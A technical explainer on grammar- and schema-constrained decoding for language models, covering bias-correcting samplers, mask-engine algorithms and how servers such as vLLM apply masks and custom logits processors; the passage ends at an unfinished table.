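Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the odds within a single request by writing several drafts side by side. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it as an alternative to standard decoding. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combined it with masks. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, set out the steps of the combined method, which repeat for each token:

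1. Extend every draft by one token, sampled under the mask.
2. Give each draft a weight equal to its unmasked probability for that token divided by its masked probability.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that heavy drafts multiply and light ones disappear.

The weight in step 2 is $Z_t$, which corrects for how much masking inflated the draft's probability. With 1,000 drafts in the {"a", "ba"} example, about 600 begin with "a" and 400 with "b". At the next token their weights are 0.1 and 0.01, so the totals are 60 and 4, and the new set holds about 940 drafts of "a" and 60 of "ba". With a single draft, redrawing changes nothing, so the method reduces to plain masking. More drafts bring it closer to conditioning, but the amount of text to generate grows roughly in proportion to their number.

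Dang and colleagues tested this on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into SQL. Accuracy rose from 59.8% with one draft to 65.4% with four and 67.2% with eight. They then added a small statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, for which the chance of finishing validly is easy to compute. Accuracy was then 69.1% with eight drafts, but only 56.2% with one. Plain masking took 8% longer per token than unconstrained generation, while the small model made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on its size. Preparing the small model took two to five hours on a graphics processor.

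A related method by Lipkin and colleagues (2025), adaptive weighted rejection sampling, avoids computing the whole mask. It draws a token from the unmasked model, tests it against the rule, and draws again without that token if the test fails. After "b" in the example, it would usually try "b", reject it and then take "a". *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* describes the method as turning its record of rejections into weights for sequential Monte Carlo. Because the engine tests only the tokens it draws, the method needs few checks when the model's most likely tokens are mostly allowed, and it suits rules that are slow to check.

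Like the mask itself, these methods usually require control of the inference server.

### Predicting the chance of finishing

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce SHIM, a method that learns an estimate of $h$ before generation. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and run a parser over them. At every token they record the parser's state, its progress through the current word or symbol, the token itself, and whether the whole output was valid. A small classifier learns to predict validity from the first three. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each token that the mask allows.

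A simple version of the classifier (logistic regression) came closer to the conditional distribution than plain masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for small programs. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues think it was faster than masking because the mask forced fewer long detours. ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, but they had capped it at 100 samples, far fewer than it needs. SHIM beat masking on three of four SQL queries.

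Özgü and colleagues measured KL divergence and speed, not whether the programs were correct. They also estimated the target distribution from the valid outputs among 1,000 unmasked samples. If a model rarely produces valid output on its own, there would be few valid examples for estimating that distribution or training the classifier.

### Training the model under the mask

Tuccio and colleagues change the model instead of the sampler. Their method, GrammarRL, trains the model with reinforcement learning and needs no correct answers. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and a beam search under the mask supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others for the same input.

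The frozen copy scores outputs without the mask because masked probabilities don't show how much the mask changed them. In the {"a", "ba"} example, "ba" has a probability of 40% with the mask but only 0.4% without it.

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. GrammarRL improved on masked greedy decoding in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 9.8 points on 100-point scales. On finding names, training with the reconstruction score alone lowered the largest model's result from 75 to 60, while training with both scores raised it to 79. Beam search on the model without this training scored higher still, at 86, but takes about three times as much computation per request.

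They also compared the smallest trained model with sequential Monte Carlo, which used ten drafts and extra checks for faithfulness to the input. On glosses, GrammarRL scored 55, masked greedy decoding 34, and sequential Monte Carlo 24. On names, GrammarRL and sequential Monte Carlo tied at 58. On abstracts, a different ten-draft method, which weighted finished outputs to correct the mask's bias, scored 44 and GrammarRL scored 40.

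After training, GrammarRL needs no more compute per request than ordinary masked decoding. But it is designed to change the model's preferences, not to match the original model's conditional distribution. It also requires access to the model's parameters and retraining for each new grammar.

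## How mask engines find the admissible tokens

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on an engine finding the admissible tokens at every step. The simplest method, which follows from the definition, is to append each token in the vocabulary to the text so far and check whether the result is still completable. This requires many checks because vocabularies are large. Li and colleagues give 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, 151,000 for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3, so a 500-token answer from Gemma 3 would take 131 million checks. In 2023, Willard and Louf found that the Guidance library went through the whole vocabulary and reread the output from its beginning at each step, so its steps became slower as the text grew.

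Another difficulty is that the rule describes characters, while the model picks tokens, whose boundaries may not match the rule's. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of the function call `foo(x="bar")`. A model may write `x="` as one token, so the engine has to recognize a complete name, a complete operator and the start of a string in one step.

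Mask engines save time by doing part of the work before generation starts. They differ mainly in how much they leave to each step.

### A table from states to tokens

For simple rules, an engine can prepare every mask in advance. The rule "exactly two digits", for example, can be written as a regular expression, a kind of text pattern that software can always convert into a finite automaton. This automaton has three states, for zero, one and two digits read, and the text may end only in the last. The engine needs to track only the current state, because nothing else about the text affects what may follow.

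Willard and Louf's library, Outlines, builds a table before generation. It takes each token, follows the automaton through the token's characters from every possible starting state, and records the states in which the automaton can read the whole token. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) also excludes tokens that lead to a dead end. For a vocabulary of "1", "12" and "123", the table is:

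| Digits so far | "1" | "12" | "123" | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed, go to 1 | allowed, go to 2 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 | allowed, go to 2 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

During generation, the engine looks up the row for the current state, uses it as the mask, and moves to the state listed for the token the sampler picks. After "1", the next mask allows only another "1", and after "12", it allows only the end token. The rule permits a hundred strings, but only "11" and "12" can be formed from this vocabulary.

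Each step is now a lookup, but building the table takes time and memory, which grow with the number of states. Koo and colleagues build the same kind of table by combining two automata. The first is a transducer, which writes output as it reads. It turns tokens into characters, so when it reads the token "123" it writes "1", "2" and "3" and returns to its starting state. The second is the rule's own automaton, which reads characters. Connecting the transducer's output to the second automaton's input, an operation called composition, produces a single automaton that reads tokens.

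The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so a given model needs only one copy for all rules. Composition is a standard operation, and fast software for it already exists. Koo and colleagues' system prepared rules about 7,000 times faster than the version of Outlines they compared it with, which makes it practical to accept a new rule with every request.

A pattern such as "any text without a line break" allows nearly every token, so a table's list for that state is almost as long as the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues instead store a ready-made mask for each common pattern of this kind, and the automaton refers to it. They also add shortcuts for rules that are hard to write as regular expressions. One shortcut permits only text copied exactly from a given source, such as a user's message, to stop a model from making things up.

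### Why nesting needs a stack

Now suppose the rule permits a number, or a list in parentheses whose items are numbers or further lists, such as ((1,2),3). After "((1", two lists are open, and the text must close both before it ends. Lists can nest to any depth, but a finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so at least two depths must share a state. That state doesn't determine how many closing parentheses the text still needs.

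A pushdown automaton solves this by using a stack, a list in which it can add or remove entries only at the top. It adds an entry for each opening parenthesis and removes one for each closing parenthesis. Pushdown automata can recognize every language that a context-free grammar describes.

Nested formats don't need a stack if their depth is limited, so a finite automaton can check output against a JSON schema that doesn't refer to itself. Koo and colleagues note that a length limit also limits depth, since an output of 100 characters can hold at most 50 pairs of parentheses. But the automaton may then need many more states than an equivalent machine with a stack.

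The simple table no longer works when the engine has to track a stack. After "((1", the token "))" is admissible and ")))" is not, but after "(((1" both are. The number of possible stacks is unlimited, so an engine can't store a row for each one.

Koo and colleagues extend their method by composing the same transducer with a pushdown automaton. The result lists the stack entries that each token removes and adds, and the engine compares these lists with the current stack at each step. The grammar must be deterministic, meaning the automaton never has a choice between two moves. If it isn't, the software reports an error and the grammar's author has to rewrite it.

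### Judging most tokens without the stack

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work by separating the tokens whose validity depends only on the top of the stack from those that may also depend on the entries below it. Its pushdown automaton has a small automaton for each grammar rule. The top of the stack holds the current position in the current rule, and the entries below it record where to resume when that rule ends. Those lower entries can therefore affect whether a token is valid if it runs past the end of the current rule, but not if it stays within that rule or enters a new one inside it.

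After "((1", the current position is inside the rule for numbers. The token "2" extends the number and is valid at any depth. The tokens ")", "))" and ")))" end the number and close one, two or three lists, so the engine needs to know how many lists are open to decide which of these tokens are valid.

Before generation, XGrammar goes through every position in the grammar and records whether each token is allowed, if that position alone determines it. At each generation step, it looks up these results and runs the automaton with the full stack only for the remaining tokens. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a grammar for JSON, 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens needed this full check.

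Many of the remaining tokens are never valid. In the list example, "x" initially has to be checked against the stack because the number could end just before it, but "x" can never follow a number in this grammar. XGrammar therefore also precomputes what text can follow each rule, and rejects any token whose remaining characters don't fit. For JSON, this reduced the number of tokens that have to be checked against the stack from 1,134 to 120.

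XGrammar checks tokens in alphabetical order, so "read", "reader" and "ready" come one after another. After checking "read", it can return to that point and test only the extra letters of the next token. Returning is quick because the engine stores earlier and current stacks in one tree that shares their common parts. If the grammar allows several readings of the text, the engine follows several stacks at once and allows a token if any of them accepts it. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the stored verdicts made mask computation about 250 times faster, a much larger gain than any of their other techniques gave.

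### Walking through the vocabulary as a tree

The engine llguidance prepares almost nothing for each grammar and computes each mask when it is needed. It arranges the vocabulary as a prefix tree, in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch (Moskal, 2026, *llguidance 1.7.0*). For example, the tokens "1", "12" and "123" lie along one branch. When the two-digit rule has one digit left to fill, the engine tries "1", which fits, and then "12", which doesn't. It can then skip "123" and every other token that begins with "12", because adding characters can't make an invalid beginning valid.

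A lexer handles the lowest level of the grammar, grouping characters into symbols such as numbers, names and parentheses so that the parser has fewer pieces to process. An ordinary lexer reads finished text. Willard and Louf note that, given "def f", it would report the Python keyword "def" and a complete name "f", although the model may be about to write "foo". A mask engine has to allow for both a complete name and an unfinished one. llguidance builds the lexer's automata during generation, adding states as the text reaches them.

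Moskal contrasts this with XGrammar, whose preparation he says often takes seconds and sometimes minutes. He develops llguidance, so this is a competitor's description.

The parser in llguidance uses Earley's algorithm, as does Formatron. In place of a stack, the parser keeps a list for every position in the text. Each list contains partly matched grammar rules, with a record of how far each match has got and where it began. Three operations extend the lists:

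1. *Predict*: if a partly matched rule next needs some larger unit, such as a list, add the rules for that unit.
2. *Scan*: if a partly matched rule next needs the character that has just arrived, move the match past it.
3. *Complete*: if a rule is fully matched, go back to the position where it began, find the rules that needed it there, and move them forward.

To test "))" after "((1", the engine first completes the number and scans the first parenthesis, which completes the inner list. It goes back to where the inner list began and finds that the outer list required an item there. The inner list is that item, so the second parenthesis completes the outer list. A third parenthesis would fail because both lists are already complete. Earley's algorithm works for every context-free grammar, including those that Koo and colleagues' method rejects as non-deterministic.

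### Matching tokens to grammar symbols

An engine with a lexer could avoid the mismatch between tokens and symbols by forbidding every token that crosses from one symbol into another. Koo and colleagues show why this is harmful with a rule that permits two function calls, foo(123) and bar(456). The model can spell each call in two ways:

| Output | Tokens | Model's score | Any token crosses symbols? |
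|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | "fo", "o(1", "2", "3)" | 0.4 | yes |
| foo(123) | "foo", "(", "123", ")" | 0.2 | no |
| bar(456) | "bar", "(", "456", ")" | 0.3 | no |
| bar(456) | "ba", "r(4", "5", "6)" | 0.1 | yes |

If the engine allows every spelling, foo(123) is more probable than bar(456), at 0.6 to 0.4. If it forbids tokens that cross symbols, bar(456) is more probable, at 0.3 to 0.2. This is the same kind of distortion as when an engine blocks one spelling of "approve". Koo and colleagues found that the grammar feature of Outlines had this restriction in 2024.

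Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, allow such tokens by working out in advance which sequences of symbols each token can produce. Their tool is called GreatGramma. In their example, the symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. The grammar permits BC, BCBC, and so on. Suppose that the text so far is "ab", so the lexer is partway through a B:

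| Next token | Symbol sequences it can lead to | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | BB or BC | allowed |
| "b" | B | allowed |
| "c" | none | forbidden |
| "ab" | BB | forbidden |
| "ac" | BC | allowed |
| "aba" | BBB or BBC | forbidden |

An "a" ends the current B and starts a new symbol, which could become a B or a C. The token is admissible because the sequence BC fits the grammar. The token "aba" would complete a second B straight after the first, which the grammar never permits.

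GreatGramma computes these sequences for every lexer state and token before generation, then reverses the resulting table so that each lexer state and sequence maps to a set of tokens. At each step, the parser checks the sequences, and the engine allows every token listed under a valid one. This saves work because many tokens share a sequence. In a programming language, for example, one check can cover thousands of tokens that only add letters to a name.

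The method follows the usual lexer convention of making each symbol as long as possible, so it always reads "++" as one increment operator, not two plus signs. This rules out some texts that would be valid if divided differently, but many standard lexers, including Python's, reject them too.

### Sorting stacks into classes

Li and colleagues developed parser stack classification, which leaves no tokens to test during generation. They prove that for each token, a finite automaton can read the parser's stack and decide whether the token is valid. In the list example, the automaton for "))" only has to check that at least two lists are open.

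Before generation, the method combines the automata for all tokens into one. This sorts every possible stack into a finite number of classes, each with a complete stored mask. Suppose that the text so far ends in a digit and that no token closes more than three lists. Then four masks cover every depth:

| Open lists | "2" | ")" | "))" | ")))" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
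| 1 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 3 or more | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A text with four open lists gets the same mask as one with four thousand, because no single token can close more than three lists. At each step, the engine classifies the stack once and retrieves the mask, which takes the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary. After the sampler picks a token, the parser still has to update the stack.

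In exchange, complex grammars can take a long time to prepare. Li and colleagues suggest that model developers or third parties publish the prepared files, and that anyone else first estimate whether they will generate enough text to justify the preparation time. The method therefore suits a widely used language such as Java better than a complicated grammar that one customer sends once.

### Why equivalent grammars differ in cost

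Two grammars for the same language give the same masks, but computing those masks can take far more work with one grammar than with the other. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both permit any string of a's and b's. In one grammar, a string is either empty or a letter followed by a string. In the other, a non-empty string is either a single letter or two non-empty strings joined.

The first grammar gives "abab" one structure, while the second gives it five because the joins can happen in different orders. For a string of 20 letters, the second gives about 1.8 billion.

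Parsers record each stretch of text once, along with every point where it can be divided, instead of listing all of these separately. Even so, letter number $t$ adds $t(t-1)/2$ new divisions, which is 4,950 for the hundredth letter and 499,500 for the thousandth. With the first grammar, the work per letter stays constant. Both grammars allow every token at every step, so the extra work doesn't change the mask.

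Alpay and Senturk prove that no engine can avoid this growth if it keeps every possible structure available. But a mask depends only on whether at least one structure is still possible, so an engine can discard the rest. Before generation, XGrammar merges positions that the same characters lead to and copies short rules into the rules that use them. Both changes give the engine fewer stacks to follow without changing the language.

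### Inserting forced text

Rules often allow only one continuation. If a schema requires an object whose only field is "decision", the field's name must follow the opening brace. The software can then insert the name instead of having the model generate it token by token, a technique called jump-forward decoding. Moskal calls the inserted tokens fast-forward tokens. The model still has to process them before it picks the next token, but it can do so in one pass, as it does with a prompt.

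Inserting forced text directly produces the same characters as the mask would, but it can change how they are divided into tokens. Take the rule that permits only "approve" or "deny", and suppose the sampler picks the single-letter token "a". The rest, "pprove", is now forced. If the software inserts it directly, the model's input contains "a" followed by pieces of "pprove", although "approve" was usually one token in its training data. The model's predictions depend on the tokens as well as the characters, so this unusual split can affect what it writes next.

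For this reason, jump-forward decoding retokenizes the text after inserting the forced part. In the example, it replaces "a" with "approve". The engine has to restore its state from before "a" and then read the new token, which is one use of XGrammar's ability to return to earlier states.

The end of the forced text can also cause problems. Suppose the forced text ends with an opening quotation mark, which the model would normally write as one token with the next few letters. Once the software has inserted the quotation mark as a separate token, the sampler can't pick the combined one. This can shift the odds between permitted outputs, as in the foo and bar example. One remedy is to hold back the last few forced characters and let the model write them under the mask.

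Inserting tokens is certain not to affect the model only if each inserted token was the only admissible one at its step. This is rare unless the forced text is very short, because a mask based on characters allows every token spelling of the text. Koo and colleagues point to an automaton by Berglund and colleagues that accepts only the spelling the model's tokenizer would produce. Adding this automaton to Koo and colleagues' transducer would leave each permitted string with one spelling.

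### Grammars that grow during generation

Sometimes part of the rule becomes known only while the model is generating text, as when a program declares a new name. An engine can handle some changes by switching between grammars it prepared earlier. Hua and colleagues describe XGrammar-2, an engine for AI agents that does this and also reuses stored results when grammars share parts.

Adding a rule is harder when it affects text the parser has already read. Suppose "top" is the only permitted name and the model has written "x = to", so the mask allows only "p". If a code analyser then reports that "total" is also available, the mask should allow "tal" as well. But the parser has no record of a partial match with "total", because that name wasn't in the grammar when it read "to".

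The obvious solution is to read the whole text again with the new grammar. Hua and colleagues' method, GramDelta, avoids this by keeping an index of the positions at which the Earley parser needed each type of unit. When "total" arrives as a new name, the engine does the following:

1. It looks up every position where the parser needed a name. In this case, that includes the position just before "to".
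2. It adds the rule for "total" at those positions.
3. It runs *predict*, *scan* and *complete* only for matches that the new rule makes possible. Here it scans "t" and "o" and finds that "tal" can follow.
4. It computes the new mask from the old and new matches together.

Hua and colleagues prove that this gives the same parser state as starting again. In their tests, it made the typical update about 11 times faster. The parser must keep its history for the whole text because a later rule could affect any earlier position.

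GramDelta can give a model more options partway through an output by adding rules, but it can't take options away. A new rule can create matches but never invalidates old ones, so the engine can keep everything it has already computed. Removing a rule would mean finding and withdrawing every match that depended on it. To tighten a rule during generation, the engine has to start again with the smaller grammar, and the existing text may no longer have any valid ending.

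### Models that do not write from left to right

All of these engines assume that the text so far has no gaps. Diffusion language models don't produce text this way. They start with a fixed number of blanks and fill them over several rounds, in any order. In each round, the model predicts a separate distribution over tokens for every blank. (Researchers also call these blanks masks, but they are unrelated to masks on logits.)

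Masking each blank separately doesn't guarantee valid output if the sampler fills the blanks independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the masks must allow "." in each blank, but the sampler can then produce "..", which is not a number.

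Dang and Ermon solve this for rules that a finite automaton can check. Suppose the model gives "." and "1" a probability of 50% each in both positions. Their method first works backwards to compute the chance of a valid result from each state of the automaton. After a first ".", the chance is 50%, because the second character must be "1". After a first "1", it is 100%. The method then samples from left to right and weights each choice by this chance. It picks "." first with probability 0.25/0.75, or one third, and produces "1.", ".1" and "11" equally often.

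This chance is the quantity $h$ from the previous section. The method can compute it exactly because a diffusion model's predictions within one round are independent of each other, so the automaton's states are enough. The sampling probabilities are therefore exact for each round, though not for the whole generation.

In every round, the method samples a complete valid text, keeps some of its tokens and turns the rest back into blanks. The kept tokens always have at least one valid completion of the right length, namely the text they came from. Sampling position by position would be slow for long texts, so the method first samples the automaton's state at the middle. The two halves are then independent, so the method can divide each again in parallel. For 1,024 positions, this takes about 10 levels of division instead of 1,024 consecutive steps.

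Dang and Ermon tested the method with Dream-7B, an open-weight diffusion model, on a function-calling benchmark. With greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. With random sampling, it rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, and generation took less than 5% longer.

Context-free grammars are harder to enforce in text with gaps. An earlier method by Mündler and colleagues checks whether any text could fill the blanks that remain after each proposed token, but ignores how many blanks there are. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose a model is writing a C program and has one blank left between the parentheses of a "for" statement. The statement needs two semicolons, which normally take two tokens. The earlier method still accepts the closing parenthesis, and the program can then no longer be completed.

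LAVE tests a proposed token by filling the gaps before it with samples from the model's predictions. An ordinary parser then checks whether any of these filled-in texts could still lead to a valid program. LAVE accepts the token if at least one could and otherwise rejects it. A rejection may be a mistake, because a filling that LAVE didn't sample might have worked. In a trial on C++ programs with randomly placed gaps, ten samples were enough to find a valid filling in 98.1% of cases with Dream-7B and 97.3% with LLaDA-8B. After several rejections in a row, LAVE falls back on an earlier filled-in text that passed the check.

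LAVE raised the share of grammatically valid outputs to nearly 100% in almost all the tests in its paper, but this is weaker than the guarantee for finite automata. LAVE's definition of a reliable constraint ignores the maximum output length, so a text can pass every check and still run out of blanks. Dang and Ermon also object that methods which propose tokens and then test them can't guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of attempts.

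## How inference servers run masks and custom logits processors

Even an exact mask engine provides a hard control only if the server applies its masks correctly. The server has to deliver each mask to the right request before the sampler draws a token, then pass the sampled token back to the engine. If a mask arrives late, reaches the wrong request or never arrives, the model can write forbidden text.

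### One request through vLLM

Suppose an online shop asks a model to decide on a refund. It sends a schema that permits one field, "decision", with the value "approve" or "deny". The same server is also handling other requests, most of them without a schema. The source code of vLLM takes the refund request through these steps:

1. A background thread compiles the schema into a form that the mask engine can use. The request waits for the thread to finish, while the server carries on with the others.
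2. The scheduler puts the request in a batch, a group of requests that the model processes together. One pass through the network then gives logits for every request in the batch.
3. The engine works out the admissible tokens on the CPU (the computer's general-purpose processor) and writes them as a row of bits, one per token.
4. The server copies the row to the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the network.
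5. The GPU sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity in the refund request's row.
6. The sampler draws a token, the engine moves to its next state, and the process continues from step 2.

Packing the mask into bits keeps the copy in step 4 small. vLLM stores 32 tokens in each four-byte integer, so a mask for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 16 kilobytes. The logits for the same row, at four bytes each, take 512 kilobytes.

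In a mixed batch, only some rows have a mask. The GPU code in vLLM looks up the mask for each row of logits and leaves rows without one unchanged. On the CPU, the server fills in masks one after another if the batch holds up to 128 constrained requests. Above that, it can divide the requests into groups of 16 and spread the groups across up to eight threads. A busy server may therefore run different code from what a developer tested with a single request.

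Once the engine reports that an output is complete, vLLM stops requesting masks for it and allows every token. This is harmless as long as the server ends the request at that point. If generation continued, the model could add any text after a valid answer.

All requests on a vLLM server share one mask engine, which can be XGrammar, llguidance, Outlines or lm-format-enforcer. The operator can name the engine at startup or leave the choice to vLLM. According to a forum answer, *General questions on structured output backend*, the automatic choice may change between releases. Since engines differ in what they wrongly allow or block, an upgrade could change which outputs a schema allows.

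### The interface for custom processors

Schemas, regular expressions, grammars and lists of choices cover most constraints. For anything else, the operator can write a logits processor, a piece of code that changes the logits before the sampler draws. vLLM loads it without any change to its own source code. The current guide, vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, divides a processor into several functions:

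- The constructor runs once, when the server starts. It reserves memory for the settings of every request that could be running at the same time.
- `add_request` runs when a request enters the batch. It reads that request's settings, stores them in the request's numbered slot, and returns whether the processor applies to the request at all.
- `apply_staged_writes`, which is optional, copies new settings to the GPU.
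- `apply` runs at each step. It receives the logits for the whole batch, with a map from rows to slots, and returns the changed logits.
- `validate_params`, also optional, rejects a request with invalid settings before it reaches the sampler.

A client passes settings in a field named `vllm_xargs`, or `extra_args` if it calls vLLM directly from Python.

The guide's example processor allows a single token, and the same design works for a fixed set such as "yes", "no" and the end token. In `add_request`, the processor checks whether the client requested the set and records the result in the slot. In `apply`, it finds the rows for the slots where the set was requested, saves the logits of the three permitted tokens, fills the rows with minus infinity, and restores the saved logits. Other rows don't change. The processor doesn't use the text generated so far, so it allows "yes no yes" as well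 as "yes". To enforce exactly one answer, it would also have to read the request's history and allow only the end token after the first word.

A mask that excludes the end token keeps the model from ending its output. vLLM's examples for *Custom Logits Processors* include a batch of four prompts to a small model, two of which allow only one token from the vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is" under this restriction, the model just repeats "also". It continues an unrestricted prompt in the same batch normally, with "in the hands of the people".

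vLLM loads processors only at startup and can't add one for a single request. Someone who sends requests to another party's vLLM server can turn on the processors that the operator installed and choose their settings, but can't supply a new one.

The guide recommends that developers provide a way to turn a processor off unless they intend it to act on every request, and its example processor is off by default. That suits a formatting feature. A restriction on what users can get from a model has to be on by default, or a user could avoid it by leaving out the setting.

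### Keeping each rule with its request

The rows of a batch keep changing because requests finish at different times. vLLM's *Logits Processors* describes the older design and gives an example with four requests, A, B, C and D. A and C finish and E arrives. E takes A's row, D moves into C's row, and then E and B swap, which leaves B, E, D. In that design, each processor received a list of additions, removals and moves, and had to rearrange its records to match. A processor that missed a move would have applied one customer's rule to another customer's text.

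The current design keeps each request in the same slot until it ends. vLLM then reuses the slot without notifying the processor that the request has ended, so `add_request` must overwrite everything in the slot. Otherwise, the processor could apply the old request's rule to the new one.

Many existing processors are simpler functions that handle one request at a time, taking the tokens so far and a row of logits. An earlier edition of vLLM's guide *Custom Logits Processors* describes a wrapper for them, `AdapterLogitsProcessor`, which keeps a separate copy of the function for each request and calls the copies row by row. This can be slower than handling the batch in one operation. The current guide describes no such wrapper, so an operator moving to the new interface would have to rewrite these functions.

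The older design also had a shortcut that could turn off a mask. Developers had to declare whether their processor could change which token had the highest logit. If they declared that it could not, vLLM skipped the processor whenever every request in the batch used greedy decoding. Skipping is correct for a filter that removes only unlikely tokens, but a word-banning processor with the wrong declaration would have worked with random sampling and had no effect when the whole batch was greedy.

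Processors can also conflict with a schema. The server applies the schema's mask before the sampler calls the processors. Adding a finite bias to a forbidden token leaves its logit at minus infinity, but a processor that overwrites the logit with a finite number makes the token possible again. In the single-token example, no token is left if the schema forbids the one that the processor keeps.

vLLM's change of interface shows how much maintenance a custom control can need. When vLLM's *Model Runner V2* introduced the redesigned core of the server, it did not yet support logits processors. The release notes for vLLM's *v0.29.0* (September 2026) made that core the default for all models, apart from a few cases that still need the old one. vLLM now refuses to load a processor written for the old interface and reports an error. For a safety control, a server that won't start is better than one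 that starts without the control.

### SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp

The other common servers divide the work similarly. SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM both use XGrammar to compute masks. AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling* describes a version of vLLM for Amazon's chips, in which the scheduler still computes the mask on the CPU and the server applies it before sampling.

Custom code is less portable because each server has its own interface. Dynamo, the NVIDIA software that runs on top of several servers, offers a common interface in which a function receives the tokens so far and a row of logits, and changes the row in place. NVIDIA provides adapters for vLLM and SGLang. TensorRT-LLM can take live Python functions, but the vLLM adapter rejects them.

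llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers as well as on servers, and includes its own grammar feature. Its users can change the sampler directly because the whole program is open source. One of vLLM's example processors began this way. It implements DRY, a penalty on repeated phrases, which a developer devised for one open-source program and others then ported to a second, to llama.cpp and finally to vLLM.

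### Overlapping CPU and GPU work

GPUs are expensive, so servers are designed to keep them busy. While the GPU runs one step, vLLM's scheduler prepares the next on the CPU. Masks make this harder because the next mask depends on a token the sampler hasn't drawn yet. If the refund model has just generated "den", the engine needs to receive "den" before it can allow "y".

The server can still save time because the only new input the network needs is the latest token, which is already on the GPU. The GPU can start calculating the next logits while the CPU receives the token, updates the engine and computes the mask. The server applies the mask to the logits just before sampling, so the GPU has to wait if the mask isn't ready by then.

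Errors in this timing can break the guarantee. If the sampler had written "den" but still used the mask for the start of the text, it could pick "approve" next and produce "denapprove". According to its release notes, vLLM 0.11.1 fixed correctness problems in overlapped scheduling, especially when it was combined with structured outputs and several other features. In January 2026, vLLM turned overlapping on by default, with support for structured outputs.

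In one of vLLM's multi-GPU modes, every GPU has its own scheduler, and all the schedulers must make the same decisions. If a schema finished compiling earlier on one scheduler than on the others, their decisions would differ and the server could lock up. In that mode, vLLM therefore compiles schemas immediately instead of in the background.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model checks by computing logits for every drafted position in one pass. The server accepts drafted tokens from left to right until one fails the check, then replaces that one with a token drawn using the large model's logits. If all of them pass, the server draws one extra token without another pass of the large model.

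With a mask, every position needs its own row. Take the rule that permits only "approve" or "deny", and suppose the small model drafts "app" and "rove":

| Row | Text so far, if the draft is right | Admissible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "approve", "app", "deny", "den" |
| 2 | "app" | "rove" |
| 3 | "approve" | end token |

To fill in these rows, vLLM computes the first mask, advances the engine by "app", computes the second, advances by "rove", and computes the third. It then returns the engine to the start, because the large model may not accept the draft. If the large model outputs "deny" instead, the server discards the second and third rows and advances the engine by "deny". If the engine rejects a drafted token while vLLM is filling in the rows, vLLM raises an error instead of continuing without the mask.

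Some methods draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence. *XGrammar-2*, by the engine's developers at MLC, describes a function that computes a mask for every branch in one pass through the tree. The CPU runs this function while the GPU checks the drafts. MLC credits the idea to the SGLang team.

Speculative decoding is harder to support in custom processors. A processor written for one row of logits per request will apply the first position's rule to all the others. This makes no difference for a fixed list of permitted tokens, but any rule that depends on the text so far must take the drafted tokens into account. The DRY processor in vLLM's examples does not do this and raises an error if the operator has enabled speculative decoding.

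That is safer than what vLLM itself used to do. According to the January 2026 release notes, a request now fails if it uses sampling settings that speculative decoding doesn't support. vLLM previously ignored those settings silently, so a client could have asked for a restriction and received a normal response with no sign that the server had dropped it.

### Free reasoning before a constrained answer

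Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A schema for the answer would prevent this if it applied from the first token. vLLM therefore applies no mask during the reasoning and starts masking once a separate reasoning parser detects the marker that ends the reasoning. The operator can choose to constrain the reasoning as well.

While the mask is off, the model can generate any token, including those that form forbidden phrases. It can also end its output before starting the answer, or keep reasoning until it reaches the length limit, and in either case the client receives no constrained answer. If users can see the reasoning, or another program acts on it, the schema does not protect them from what the reasoning contains.

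The server must also find the exact point where the reasoning ends. If it starts the engine too early, the engine parses the end of the reasoning as the beginning of the answer. Speculative decoding makes this more likely because one step can include the last words of the reasoning, the marker and the first words of the answer. vLLM usually waits until the next step to advance the engine. The notes for v0.29.0 include a fix for false engine errors after speculative decoding crossed this boundary. Another fix limits the search for the marker to the current turn, which suggests that the server could otherwise detect a marker from an earlier turn by mistake.

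### Structural tags

Agents (models that act by calling software tools) must produce outputs with several parts, some free-form and some constrained. XGrammar-2 describes these outputs with structural tags, which are building blocks that a developer can nest and combine. The grammar covers the whole output, so the engine tracks where one part ends and the next begins.

MLC gives an example for the model DeepSeek V4. The model reasons about a question on the weather in Beijing, tells the user that it will look the answer up, and calls a tool named get_weather. The structural tag treats each part differently:

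| Part of the output | What the mask allows |
|---|---|
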